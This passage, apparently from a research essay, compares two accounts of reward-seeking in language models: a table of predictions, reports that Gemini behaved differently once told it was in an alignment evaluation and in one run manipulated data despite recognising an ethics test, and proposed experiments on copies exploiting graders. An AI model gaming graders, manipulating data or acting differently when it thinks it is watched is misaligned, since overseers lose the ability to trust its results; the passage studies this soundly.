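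| The model takes a safety test for a puzzle | It looks for the clever solution, and behaves well once it learns that good conduct earns the reward | It may go on solving the puzzle even after it recognises the test |
| The model takes a crudely graded exercise for a casual conversation | It works honestly, then takes a shortcut once it learns that the grader rewards one | It goes on working honestly even after it learns about the shortcut |

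Telling Gemini that it was in an alignment evaluation stopped its misconduct in the puzzle case. A reward objective would predict this, but the statement might instead have switched Gemini to a different behavior. The second explanation better fits the run in which Gemini recognised an ethics test and manipulated the data anyway. The first could still be right if Gemini was unsure about the test or believed that the testers wanted ingenuity.

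The belief experiments support the first account within programming. OpenAI's procedure gives copies with opposite beliefs the same task, so the task's appearance can't explain a difference between them. However, short coding exercises look like training tasks, and the second account also allows flexible pursuit of reward on those. To distinguish the accounts, researchers could put the same copies in a casual conversation about software design, with no tests and no request for a high score. If each copy's advice moved toward what it believed the grader preferred, the copies would be pursuing reward even outside tasks that look graded.

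The answer would affect where developers should expect trouble. If context selects the behavior, the greatest risk is in real work that resembles an exercise, such as when an agent with access to a company's systems runs overnight toward a numerical target. Changing the format or adding check-ins might then be enough to restore the better behavior. If the model instead has a single reward objective, changing the format would help only if it changed what the model expected its grader to reward, and the model would also exploit a weak grader that it discovered behind an ordinary-looking request.
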